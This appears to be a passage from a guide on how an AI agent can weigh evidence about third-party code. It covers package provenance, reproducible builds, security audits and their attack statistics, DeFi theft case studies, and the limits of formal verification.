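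Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. The average is only several hundred a month per package, although one of them could be a dependency of something much larger. Bloom did the count itself and has a commercial interest in the subject. Bloom says in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) that it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages.

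A spokesperson for GitHub, which owns npm, told Zorz's publication, Help Net Security, that the company had validated the report and shipped fixes, but GitHub gave no number. Bloom's researcher Golan Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

Accounts differ slightly on which repositories the flaw affected. Zorz describes it as affecting any approved repository whose old name had become free. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the repository must never have published a version of the package, because npm began checking the permanent number after the first release. Myers's own explanation supports this narrower account. If it is right, the flaw mainly affected maintainers who had set up Trusted Publishing and never used it.

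Since October 2, unused approvals have expired after 48 hours. npm's documentation says that the first successful release ties the approval to the repository's "immutable identity". GitHub's statement didn't say whether it had also tied approvals that already had releases before the change.

GitHub already knew about the underlying mistake. In April 2026, about six weeks before Bloom's report, GitHub (2026) announced that tokens for logging in to cloud services would include permanent numbers, because the new owner of a recycled name could otherwise pass for the old one. PyPI's documentation describes a similar gap for projects on GitLab. If someone deletes a GitLab account and another person registers its name, PyPI accepts the new owner's tokens. So a valid record is good evidence of which repository name a package came from, but somewhat weaker evidence of who controlled that name.

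### Rebuilding a package independently

A more demanding check is to rebuild the package and compare the results. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Many builds fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a timestamp in the output. Solarin and colleagues point out that even a reproducible build is of little use to outsiders who don't know which commit, tools and commands the maintainer used. They call a build verifiable if an outsider can recover these details, starting from the published archive.

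In one study, researchers used an automatic system to test how often published packages could be reproduced from their source, using a dataset of 34,005 packages. The system looked for the commit each package was built from in provenance records, information inside the archive and the repository's history. It then rebuilt the package with the registry's standard commands and compared the result with the published archive, accepting any of three levels of agreement. The strictest level required identical archives. The next required identical files but allowed differences in packing details such as timestamps. The loosest also allowed differences in documentation and other material that doesn't run.

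Of the rebuilds that finished, roughly 53% to 87% matched, depending on the registry. The share of all packages that outsiders can confirm must be lower, since these figures leave out packages with no repository link and builds that failed. The biggest obstacle was finding the right commit. Most mismatches came from unrecorded build tool versions, files that the release workflow generated, and changes to the source. Many were small, so an agent that finds a mismatch should examine the differing files rather than make an accusation.

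A successful match is much stronger evidence because it rules out tampering between the commit and the archive, unless the same intruder also reached the rebuilder's machine or tools. According to SLSA, a clean rebuild at TanStack would have differed from the poisoned build. The check would not have exposed malicious code already in the commit, because the rebuild would have included it too.

Few agents will rebuild 80 packages for a task as small as adding a spreadsheet button, but they can use other people's rebuilds. Google's OSS Rebuild project rebuilds popular packages on npm, PyPI and the Rust registry. Some independent rebuilders also offer their own copies for download, which protects users from an intrusion into the original project's build system but requires them to trust the rebuilder instead.

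### Whether anyone has read it

Even an exact match between package and source is little reason to trust the code if nobody has reviewed the source. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* measured how much of the code in package updates had been reviewed. Of 918 npm packages, only 5 had full review of their updates and 386 had none. Of 780 PyPI packages, 162 had full review and 185 had none. These figures are from 2022, before AI reviewers became common, and review rates are probably higher today.

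The amount of code is a large part of the problem. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) found that 50 widely used npm packages each depended on about 84 others on average, including development tools. The average for PyPI was about 10. Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, before counting dependencies. No person will read all of that. An agent can read some of it, but testing is needed to find out how reliably it recognises flaws or code disguised to look harmless.

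Download counts are weak evidence that anyone has reviewed the code, because each user can assume that another has checked it. Even a review of the repository may have covered an older commit, or missed a generated file that is only in the release archive. When maintainers say their code has been reviewed, the agent should look for who reviewed it and which commit they read.

### Whether open source is safer

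Supporters of open source argue that public code attracts more people who find and report flaws, but attackers can read it too. In a 2002 paper on open and closed systems, the security researcher Ross Anderson gave a reason to expect that publishing code helps attackers and defenders equally.

Suppose testers have searched a program for *t* hours, and the remaining flaws now turn up at a rate of about *K*/*t* per hour, where *K* is a constant. Hiding the source makes everyone's searching less effective by a factor of λ. The testers' *t* hours are then equivalent to only *t*/λ hours with the source, so more flaws remain, and an attacker who had the source would find them at a rate of about λ*K*/*t*. But the attacker doesn't have the source either, which lowers the rate by the same factor, back to about *K*/*t*. Under these assumptions, publishing the source doesn't change how quickly an attacker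 finds flaws.

The result depends on secrecy slowing attackers and honest testers equally. If a company's own testers have the source and outsiders don't, the attacker's rate falls to *K*/(λ*t*), and secrecy helps. If publication brings in many more honest testers, *t* grows and openness helps. Which case applies varies by project. XZ had public source but very few maintainers, so for most of its life it benefited little from being open.

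Hiding the source code probably slows attackers less for smart contracts than for other software. The bytecode is public, attackers can test exploits on a private copy of the blockchain, and AI models are making decompiled code easier to understand. An honest outsider has less reason to do that work for a contract whose developers have hidden the source.

We can't yet settle the question with loss figures. Public lists of DeFi thefts sort them by amount and technique, and there seems to be no good comparison of contracts with and without published source. Raw totals would be misleading because most large protocols publish their source, so much of the money available to steal is in contracts anyone can read. A fair comparison would have to account for how much money the contracts held and for how long.

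An agent can choose between two contracts without settling the general argument. It can check published source, or find someone who has, but it can learn much less from bare bytecode. It should count missing source against a contract that takes deposits from strangers, because publishing takes little effort and the developers chose not to do it.

### When the compiler is at fault

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a limit to what reading source code can reveal in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a compiled program. Thompson imagined one altered to insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and to insert the alteration itself whenever it compiled a new compiler. The attacker could then remove every trace from the source of both programs, and the compiled login program would still have the backdoor.

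Source verification for contracts also misses problems introduced by the compiler, because it uses the same compiler as the developer. In July 2023, thieves took roughly $70 million from trading pools on the exchange Curve. Some versions of the compiler for Vyper, another contract language, had incorrectly applied a protection that the programmers had written into the source. The fault was accidental, but readers of the source would have seen a safeguard that didn't work in the compiled contract.

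In the 2000s, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a partial answer to Thompson. Someone compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the build is reproducible, the two should be identical, and any difference needs an explanation. This would expose Thompson's alteration unless the second compiler had it too, but it would not expose an honest mistake in the source, like Vyper's. An agent adding a package to a web page has little reason to go that far, since an attacker could compromise the package much more easily by stealing a maintainer's password.

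## What a security audit shows

Published source lets anyone read the code, and a security audit is evidence that particular people read a stated version of it. Audits are common for smart contracts, where one mistake can cost millions of dollars and the developers may be unable to correct it after launch. They are rarer for packages, partly because maintainers release new versions often, so a review soon goes out of date. A company that runs a remote service may instead offer a SOC 2 report, in which accountants examine how the company controls access to its systems. The report is useful evidence about the company's procedures but weak evidence about the code that answers an agent's requests.

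### From engagement to report

An audit normally starts when developers hire a security firm for a fixed fee. The two sides agree on the audit scope, which is the set of files, versions and questions that the audit will cover. The developers then freeze the code, meaning that they stop changing it and give the auditors one commit to review. Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, describe the usual steps after that:

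1. The auditors read the code, looking for flaws and checking that it does what the developers intended.
2. They use static analysis tools, which search the code for common errors without running it.
3. They run the code in a controlled environment to find errors that appear only in use.
4. They consider the economics, such as whether somebody could profit by manipulating the way a lending protocol sets its interest rates.
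5. They send their findings to the developers, who make fixes, and then test the code again. This can happen several times before the final report.

An audit takes weeks and sometimes months. The fee doesn't usually depend on the result, but the developers choose the auditor, and some reports never become public. Auditing smart contracts requires no licence and has no generally accepted standard, so two similar-looking reports can represent very different amounts of effort.

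Auditors grade each finding by severity. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) collected 23,818 findings that 22 firms published between January 2022 and March 2026. About 17% were critical or high, and about 60% were low or informational, so a long list of findings is not in itself a bad sign. A short list may come from good code or from a hurried review. The largest category in the collection, with 14.6% of findings, was faulty business logic, where the code may run without an error but apply the wrong rule.

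According to Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, a conventional audit doesn't cover how the developers store their keys, how they build and deploy the code, who hosts the website, or whether a third-party component is safe.

### Bug bounties

An audit ends with the final report, whereas a bug bounty can run for as long as the protocol does. The developers offer a reward to anyone who reports a flaw, and they pay more for serious flaws. Independent researchers examine the live contracts, including any changes since launch. Landsman and colleagues found that security firms carried out more than 91% of reviews before launch, while bounty hunters carried out 77% of those after it.

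Bounties give researchers a reason to keep looking after the auditors finish, but they leave less of a record of what was checked. An audit report lists the code that the auditors reviewed. A bounty doesn't oblige anyone to review anything, and a programme may have received no reports because nobody read the code.

An agent can check whether a bug bounty programme is still open, whether it covers the contract in question, and how the top reward compares with the money at risk. A $50,000 reward is a modest incentive if a thief could use the same flaw to take $20 million. Some platforms also run competitions in which many researchers review frozen code for a few weeks. These competitions are closer to an audit because they have a fixed scope and end with a report.

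### What to read in the report

The agent should get the report from the auditor's own website or repository, because a project could have edited its copy or made up the whole document. The report should give the hash of the commit that the auditors reviewed, since without it the agent can't tell which code they read. It often gives a second hash for the code after the fixes, and the agent can compare that commit with the verified source at the contract's address. The audit still applies if only a comment has changed, but if the developers have added a function, nobody may have reviewed it, and it could affect the functions that the auditors did check.

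An audit may cover only part of a protocol. If 12 of a protocol's 40 contracts were audited, the agent needs to know whether those 12 include the contract it will call and that contract's dependencies. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) recommends that auditors also list the deployed addresses, the dependencies and the privileged roles (accounts with special powers).

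Many reports are vague about what the auditors checked. Zhou and colleagues read 30 reports from six firms, looking for explicit mentions of common problems. All six firms had checked for inconsistent access control in at least one report, but only 19 of the 30 reports mentioned it. If a report doesn't mention a problem, the auditors may have checked for it and found nothing, or they may not have checked.

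The agent should also look for unresolved findings. Auditors usually mark each finding as fixed, partly fixed or acknowledged, and "acknowledged" often means that the developers know about the problem and have left it in place. This hardly matters if the finding is about coding style, but if it is a serious flaw in withdrawals, it is a good reason not to deposit. The agent should read the developers' replies too, because they accept some risks on the basis of a promise, such as that administrators will never misuse a power.

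An audit's date matters mainly because of what has changed since. An old audit of unchanged code can still be good evidence, though the auditors couldn't have looked for a type of flaw that nobody had yet described.

An agent can confirm that the auditing firm exists and lists the project as a client, but judging the firm's quality is harder because popularity is a poor guide. Landsman and colleagues found that after attackers hacked a client, an auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months, but they found no significant loss after six or twelve months.

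Much of this checking could be automated. ERC-7512, a draft standard for Ethereum, would record each audit on the blockchain with the contract it covers, the date, a hash and a link to the report. For now, an agent usually has to find these details in a PDF. The agent's model can extract them, but ordinary software should compare the hashes and addresses.

### Attack rates with and without an audit

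Checking audits is worthwhile only if they are a sign of lower risk. The simplest test is to compare how often attackers hit audited and unaudited protocols. Zhou and colleagues matched 776 Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain protocols from DefiLlama's list with known attacks up to April 2022. Attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.09%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.49%). They conclude that an audit can cut the chance of an attack by a factor of four, but call this a "rough approximation" because it rests on only 56 attacked protocols.

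An agent could use these figures to update its estimate of the risk. This is easiest with odds, which compare the number of protocols that attackers hit with the number that they didn't. Before the agent knows whether a protocol has an audit, the odds of an attack are 56 to 720, or about 1 to 13. It multiplies these odds by a factor that depends on how much more common audits are in one group than in the other:

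- Of the 56 attacked protocols, 23 had an audit (41%). Of the 720 others, 540 had one (75%). Finding an audit therefore multiplies the odds by 0.41/0.75, or about 0.55, which gives 23 to 540.
- Of the 56 attacked protocols, 33 had no audit (59%). Of the 720 others, 180 had none (25%). Finding no audit multiplies the odds by 0.59/0.25, or about 2.4, which gives 33 to 180.

The agent can apply the same factors to a different starting estimate. If other evidence suggests a 2% chance of an attack, finding an audit lowers the estimate to about 1.1%, and finding none raises it to about 4.6%. A missing audit changes the estimate more than an audit does because most protocols in this sample had one.

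These factors are unreliable because developers choose whether to get an audit. Careful teams may be more likely to pay for one and also write better code. Suppose audits have no effect, and attackers hit 2% of protocols from careful teams and 25% of those from careless teams. If careful teams wrote 91% of the audited protocols and 41% of the unaudited ones, the attack rates would be about 4% with an audit and 16% without, almost exactly what Zhou and colleagues found.

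An agent can use audits to judge risk without knowing whether they prevent attacks. Even in this invented example, audited protocols are safer on average, and an agent that knew nothing else would be right to prefer them. But if the agent already knows from the project's source and history that the team is careful, the risk is 2% with or without an audit, and multiplying by 0.55 counts the same carefulness twice. An audit also becomes weaker evidence of safety if careless teams learn that audits attract deposits and start buying cheap ones.

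Zhou and colleagues took audit status from databases as they stood in June 2022, after the attacks, so some protocols may have got their first audit because of an attack. If that was true of five of the 23, the attack rates would have been 3.2% for protocols with a prior audit and 17.4% for those without, and audits would look better. But the databases may also have missed old audits of protocols that closed after a theft, which would make audits look better than they were.

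The same paper also uses a statistical model to estimate how much harm attacks did, and finds no strong evidence that preventive defences (audits and the ability to pause a protocol) reduced it. This doesn't contradict the attack rates, because the model covers only protocols that had been attacked. An audit could prevent many attacks without reducing the harm done by the rest.

### Comparing similar projects

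A larger study, by Landsman and colleagues, analysed 4,108 protocols that launched between January 2020 and January 2025. In the simplest comparison, protocols with an audit were more likely to be hacked than those without. The study drew on nearly 10,000 audit reports and more than 300 security breaches. About 46% of the protocols had an audit before launch, and attackers hacked about 4% of the protocols within six months of launch.

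Audits are unlikely to attract thieves. The protocols that sought audits tended to use oracles, run on several blockchains and hold more money, all of which can increase risk. Landsman and colleagues compare this with police stations, which are more common in high-crime areas but don't cause the crime. Selection can therefore distort a comparison of audited and unaudited protocols in either direction, making audits look too good if careful teams seek them and too bad if risky projects do.

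The researchers tried to address the problem in two ways. They first matched audited protocols with unaudited ones that were similar in funding, social media activity and use of oracles, among other features. The matched groups showed no reliable difference in the number of hacks or the size of losses. But matching can balance only the features the researchers measured, and they did not measure the programmers' skill.

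The other way was to use an event that changed who got an audit without otherwise affecting who got hacked, which economists call an instrument. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a protocol had been audited. Protocols governed by votes of their token holders seem to have responded more than others, with their audit rate rising about 11 percentage points. Landsman and colleagues used this shift to estimate the effect of audits and again found no reliable benefit. The shift was small and the sample contained only about 200 hacked protocols, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

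The results were better for what the paper calls top-tier auditors, the three firms with the largest market share at the time (CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken). Two methods that use instrumental variables showed fewer hacks and smaller losses among protocols with these auditors. A third method, which corrects for the fact that only some protocols hire any auditor, showed no reliable advantage.

One of these instruments is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which projects with public code on GitHub became about 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier auditor, perhaps because they could check more of the code themselves. The calculation assumes that ChatGPT affected hacks at these projects only by changing their choice of auditor. This is doubtful because attackers could also use ChatGPT to search public code for flaws. Any extra hacks that followed would make top-tier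 auditors look more useful than they were.

Landsman and colleagues also found fewer hacks and smaller losses after protocols started bug bounties, both in a simple comparison and in a calculation that again uses ChatGPT's release. The earlier calculation assumes that the release affected hacks only through the choice of auditor, and this one assumes that it affected them only through bounties, so at least one of the assumptions is false. The bounty estimate is also suspiciously large. It implies that a bounty lowers the chance of a hack by about 28 percentage points, when only about 4% of protocols were hacked in their first six months.

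The direction of these results is more believable than their size. An agent can reasonably count a well-known auditor or an active bounty slightly in a protocol's favour, but it shouldn't give much credit for an audit by a firm it knows nothing about. It should also check when the audit or bounty began, because a protocol may have added its protection after a hack. Protocols often upgrade their auditor after a hack, and a hack makes them 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to start a bounty within six months.

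### Losses inside and outside the scope

Gattermayer and colleagues studied 135 attacks from the first half of 2026, with total losses of about $940 million, to see whether each went through something auditors had reviewed. They found a public audit from before the attack for 68 of them and read every report they could find. Of these 68 attacks, 46 were outside the scope of every audit, 20 were within the scope of at least one, and 2 couldn't be determined.

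Incidents outside the scope of the audits accounted for 94.4% of the money lost at the 68 audited projects. Most of that came from two thefts, at KelpDAO ($292 million) and Drift ($285 million), and without them the share falls to 72.1%. Smaller examples include a stolen signing key at Taiko Bridge and a third-party script on Polymarket's website, neither of which involved a flaw in an audited contract.

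For the 20 incidents inside the scope, the time since the closest relevant audit ranged from 3 to 56 months, with a median of 18. This doesn't show that old audits are less reliable, because the dataset doesn't include old audits of protocols that attackers never hit. The count of 20 may be a little high because it includes cases where the affected contract was in the stated scope but nobody confirmed that the auditors had reviewed the same version. Only one person classified each incident, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed.

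CoinGecko's *2026 State of Crypto Security Report* (2026) covers 245 incidents from January 2025 to July 2026, of which 147 involved previously audited projects. Its much-quoted figure for attacks inside the audit's scope is about 11%, but news reports disagree about what this is a share of. Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin and Crypto Security Losses Hit $3.63 Billion as Attacks Outrun Audits* (2026) gives it as a share of all incidents, while dev.ua's *Crypto platforms lost $3.63 billion due to cyberattacks* gives it as a share of attacks on audited projects.

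A third possibility is that the 11% started as a share of the money lost. Crowdfund Insider reports that attacks inside the scope cost $396 million, which is 10.9% of the $3.63 billion total. The table shows how the comparison between the two datasets changes under each interpretation.

| Attacks inside the scope, as a share of | Gattermayer and colleagues | CoinGecko |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 20 of 135 (14.8%) | About 11%, on one reading |
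| Incidents at audited projects | 20 of 68 (29.4%) | About 11%, on another reading |
| All money lost | $35 million of $940 million (3.7%) | $396 million of $3.63 billion (10.9%) |

If the 11% is a share of all incidents, the two datasets nearly agree. If it is a share of incidents at audited projects, Gattermayer and colleagues found almost three times the share inside the audit scope. Measured by money lost, CoinGecko's figure is higher, possibly because its period includes two large losses from flawed contracts in 2025, $223 million at Cetus and $128 million at Balancer. If CoinGecko counted both as inside the scope, they would account for most of the $396 million.

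The datasets also cover different things. CoinGecko includes exchanges such as Bybit, where attackers took about $1.4 billion by compromising a service the exchange used to sign transactions. Including exchanges adds incidents that no contract audit could have prevented. The meaning of "scope" may differ too. InternetUA's *Криптоплатформи втратили $3,63 млрд через хакерські атаки з початку 2025 року* (2026) describes the 11% as flaws within the standard scope of an audit, which would mean the things auditors usually check. Gattermayer and colleagues used the scope of the actual reports. A contract that the developers added after the audit could be inside the standard scope but outside the scope of every report.

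Beyer's figures show the same mismatch over a longer period. In 218 incidents between 2022 and March 2026, stolen private keys and social engineering (tricking people into giving access) caused about 44% of losses, but auditors rarely report them in their published findings. Faulty business logic, the most common finding, caused 3.8% of losses. This could be because auditors catch most of these mistakes before a thief can use them, or because most would never have cost much, and the figures fit both explanations.

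Many of these numbers come from companies that sell security services. Gattermayer and Kalivoda work for ack3, which published the dataset, and Hacken and CertiK also sell audits. The finding that most losses lie outside the scope suits audit firms because it suggests that auditors were not at fault and helps the firms sell broader services, such as ack3's AI scan of code beyond the agreed scope. The counts may still be right, and Gattermayer and colleagues disclose the conflict and have published their data. But deciding whether a loss was outside the scope takes judgement, and these researchers have an interest in the answer.

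### Why a list of incidents can't show whether audits work

By CoinGecko's count, 147 of 245 victims (60%) had an audit, a majority that headlines about these datasets tend to stress. As with published source, that share means little unless we know how common audits were among all the projects that attackers could have hit.

If 73% of those projects had an audit, as in the sample of Zhou and colleagues, audited projects would make up a smaller share of the victims than of all projects, and their risk would be about 43% lower than that of unaudited ones. If only 46% had one, as in the sample of Landsman and colleagues, their risk would be about 76% higher. Neither 73% nor 46% is right for CoinGecko's mixture of exchanges and protocols, but the example shows that the same list of victims can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the share of all projects that were audited, which the list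 doesn't include.

Hacken's *The Q1 2026 Blockchain Security & Compliance Report Is Here* (2026) counts 28 attacks on smart contracts in the first quarter of 2026. The average loss was $6.3 million at the six audited projects and $4.3 million at the four unaudited ones. Hacken attributes the difference to audited projects holding more value, which is plausible. But the averages are very weak evidence because they cover only ten projects, and Hacken couldn't determine whether the other 18 had an audit.

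The share of attacks outside the scope has the same weakness. It would be 100% if auditors had removed every flaw from the code they reviewed, but it would also be high if they had removed none and reviewed only a small part of each system. Gattermayer and colleagues say that their dataset "cannot estimate audit effectiveness", and the same is true of the other datasets. A better test would be to follow a group of protocols from launch, record what each audit covered and how much money was at risk, and count attacks on reviewed and unreviewed parts separately.

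Lists of incidents are still useful for learning what audits miss. Once an agent has found a good audit of the right version, it can use these lists to decide what to check next, such as who holds the keys and whether the code has changed.

### Resolv and Venus

Resolv, which issues a digital dollar called USR, had 18 audits by Hacken's count. In March 2026 an attacker broke into its cloud systems and got control of a signing key that could authorise new USR. The attacker created 80 million unbacked USR and made about $25 million, though CertiK puts the loss at $26.8 million. The audits reviewed the contracts, so they could not have shown that the key was safe in the cloud.

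Gattermayer and colleagues put Resolv outside the scope because the attack began with stolen credentials. Hacken includes Resolv among the six audited projects in its list of contract attacks, but elsewhere in the same report it puts the loss under access control.

Resolv's contracts probably contributed to the loss. Hacken argues that a limit on how much USR the key could create per transaction or per hour would have kept the loss to a fraction of what it was. An auditor could see from the source code, without access to Resolv's cloud systems, that the contracts had no such limit, and some of the 18 audit reports may have mentioned it. An agent reading those reports would have done better to check what each privileged key could do than to count the audits.

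Five firms had reviewed the lending protocol Venus, which attackers also hit in early 2026. In this case the flaw was in the contracts. Developers had known since 2022 that protocols based on the code of Compound, an older protocol, could have this weakness, and Venus is one of them. According to Hacken, attackers had used the same type of flaw against Venus's own contracts on another blockchain 13 months before the 2026 attack.

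Hacken says this type of attack often falls outside a traditional code review. That may explain how five firms reviewed Venus without preventing the loss, even though the faulty calculation was in the protocol's code. An audit's scope determines which questions auditors ask as well as which files they read. An auditor can read every line of a contract without asking what happens if someone spends nine months building up a position in one token, as this attacker did.

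If a protocol is based on older code, an agent can look up the original's known flaws and search the audit reports for each one. If the reports don't mention a flaw, the agent can look for the fix in the source code or ask the developers. Venus had already lost money to the same type of flaw, which would have given an agent a second reason to ask.

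## What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves mathematically that a contract has certain properties under every possible sequence of calls, including those an auditor might never think of. A computer usually checks each step of the proof. An agent will mostly come across such proofs for smart contracts and cryptographic libraries, and hardly ever for an ordinary npm package. A proof can be stronger evidence than an audit, but only about the properties that somebody chose to specify.

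### The parts of a proof

A proof about code has four parts:

- the program, or a model of it (a simplified description that leaves out some details)
- the specification, which is the exact statement of what the code must do
- the assumptions about everything outside the program, such as the compiler, the network and any other contracts it calls
- the checker, which is software that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones

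A formal verification proof shows that a program meets its specification in every possible run during which the proof's assumptions are true. If an assumption is false in some run, the proof is still correct, but it guarantees nothing about that run.

A proof about a model can miss bugs in the software that people run. The testing company Antithesis gives the example of Raft, a method that lets several computers keep identical records. Raft's core has a formal specification, but programmers make mistakes when they turn it into working code.

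Proofs about code often depend on many assumptions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and formally verified. The proofs assume, among other things, that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the operating system supplies good random numbers. They also don't rule out someone learning a secret by timing the program.

Developers can sometimes replace one assumption with another. Amazon's Clean Rooms service uses a verified program to add random noise that protects people's privacy. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the program's developers wrote their own tool to extract the code so they wouldn't have to rely on the usual compiler, but they now have to trust that tool.

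### Proofs and tests

lean-zip is a compression library written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs about them. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes its main theorem, which is that compressing any data smaller than 1 GiB and then decompressing it gives back the original. Testers could never establish this by trying inputs. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> different inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 38 million years for those alone.

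Tests run the real program on a real machine, so they can fail because of a compiler bug or an unreliable network, problems that a proof might assume don't exist. They can also expose a mistake in the specification, if the tester knows the right answer.

The lean-zip theorem is also narrower than it sounds. On its own, it would hold for a library that compressed nothing and returned its input unchanged. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an agent may well want to open a file from a stranger. lean-zip has other theorems, but an agent would have to read them to learn what they add.

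### A vault with a wrong price

Suppose somebody has proved that a vault contract pays each user their number of shares times the price. A user cashes in 100 shares when the true price is $1, but an outside price feed reports $2. The vault pays $200 instead of $100, and the proof still holds. If the vault started with $1,000 and 1,000 shares, the other users now have $800 for 900 shares, or about $0.89 each.

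Which assumption failed depends on what "price" means in the specification. If it means the true price, the proof depends on the feed being accurate. The feed was inaccurate, so the proof doesn't cover this payment. If "price" means whatever the feed reports, the proof's assumptions all held and the vault did what the specification required. The assumption that failed was the depositors' belief that the reported price would be right. Contract specifications often use the reported price because it is the only price the code can read.

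Before depositing, an agent could have discovered that the vault relied on an outside price feed, compared that feed with prices elsewhere, and checked whether the vault rejects sudden jumps. But if the feed was accurate on the day of the deposit and went wrong a month later, the agent could have known only that such a failure was possible.

### Verified protocols that lost money

On February 22, 2026, an attacker emptied a lending pool run by an organisation called YieldBlox DAO by manipulating a price. The pool used Blend V2, a set of contracts that lets anyone create a lending pool and choose its price feed. BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026) reports that the attacker pushed the price of a token called USTRY from about $1.06 to about $107, borrowed against the overvalued tokens and took more than $10 million. For one loan of about $1 million, the attacker put up 12,881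 USTRY, which the pool valued at roughly $1.38 million but which were worth less than $14,000 at the earlier price.

BlockSec blames YieldBlox's choice of price source, not Blend's core contracts. Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar* reports that the feed's operator, Reflector, insisted it had "quoted correct prices". That may be true in that the feed reported the market's latest price. The false assumption was that this price reflected what the token was worth. A caller could have seen the danger, because hourly trading in that market had fallen below $1 before the theft.

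The security company Certora finished a proof about the first version of Blend in January 2025 (*Blend V1*, 2025). Blend V2 then went through a public competition, Code4rena's *Blend V2 Audit + Certora Formal Verification* (2025), which set aside up to $20,000 of its $125,000 in prizes for formal verification. Code4rena reports that reviewers found 3 high-severity and 18 medium-severity flaws.

For the competition, the developers stated one main invariant, a property that must stay true whatever anyone does. It was that users cannot borrow or withdraw funds unless their collateral covers their debts by a set margin. The attacker's loans apparently met this condition at the price the pool was using, so a proof of the invariant would have remained valid throughout the theft.

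Balancer V2 is a clearer case of a missing specification. Certora verified some of its pools in 2022. *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), Certora's account of the attack, explains that this work had proved two properties: users' balances of a pool's own token could never add up to more than the total supply, and nobody could create new pool tokens without adding assets to the pool. Neither property covered rounding in individual swaps. The code rounded one number down when it should have rounded up, so the pool sometimes charged slightly too little, and attackers found a way to magnify this error.

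Both properties could hold during a theft. Suppose a pool has $1,000 in assets and 1,000 pool tokens, and someone swaps $0.99 worth of one asset for $1.00 worth of another. The pool now has $999.99, and nobody has created any pool tokens, so there are still 1,000. Both proved properties still hold, but each pool token is worth slightly less than before. If the attacker can repeat the swap cheaply enough, the losses add up.

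Certora says that either of two further properties would have caught the flaw: that swapping a token for another and back never yields a profit, or that no operation reduces the value of a pool token. It says it routinely proves such properties for other protocols. The model was also part of the problem, because Certora had simplified the pool's arithmetic to make the proof manageable, which can hide small rounding errors.

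The developers had noticed the rounding, and a comment in the source code says they expected its effect "to be minimal". This was an assumption about how people would use the pool, and an agent reading the code could have asked whether anyone had tested it. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) warns that the simple rule of rounding in the protocol's favour no longer catches every edge case, and recommends that developers document and test their invariants thoroughly.

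Even the redesigned Balancer V3 doesn't have a complete proof. Certora proved the property about swapping back and forth for a simplified version of the pools, and added tests where the full calculations were too complex for its tool.

Nobody seems to have published loss rates for DeFi protocols with and without formal verification. Balancer and Blend show that verified protocols can lose money, but not how often they do. A comparison would face the same selection problems as the studies of audits, and perhaps worse ones, because protocols with proofs often have audits and bug bounties too, as Balancer did. Many large losses would have happened whatever the developers had proved about their contracts. At KelpDAO, for example, Runtime Verification notes that the contract did what its designers intended, and the attacker got in through a signer outside the blockchain.

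### Searching verified software for bugs

Better evidence comes from researchers who deliberately looked for bugs in verified software. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the others', the compiler that produced it probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

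One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that much of it translates programs correctly. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its unverified front end that made it produce wrong code. Two more came from the formal model of the processor, which omitted a limit on how large one number could be. They found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle part, even after about six years of processor time. That is impressive because they had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in this part of a compiler, and it found them there in all the other compilers.

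According to a reply to Regehr in *Trust, But Verify*, later tests found cases where CompCert stopped with an internal error. These errors don't contradict the proof, which covers the code CompCert produces but doesn't guarantee that it always produces code.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that keep data on several computers. They read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with lost or duplicated network messages and failed disk operations. They found 16 bugs, most of them in the thin layer of code that connects the verified parts to the network and disk. One server, for instance, crashed when a request did not arrive in one piece.

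One bug was in a build tool that could report that a program had passed verification when the prover had crashed. Another was a check that compared a condition with itself, so it could never fail. The researchers also removed a system's protection against carrying out a request twice by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed because the specification didn't require that protection.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how the systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the computers stay in agreement. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in four unverified systems within a year. The unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, so the comparison is rough. But there is good reason to expect fewer bugs in verified code, because a bug survives only if a programmer makes a mistake and another mistake,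 in the specification or the checker, hides it.

More recent searches have found a similar pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which an AI agent was asked to attack lean-zip, with the proofs and documentation removed so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran the library more than 105 million times on automatically varied inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found one in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. It also found that a malformed file could crash the part of the library that reads archives, which nobody had proved anything about.

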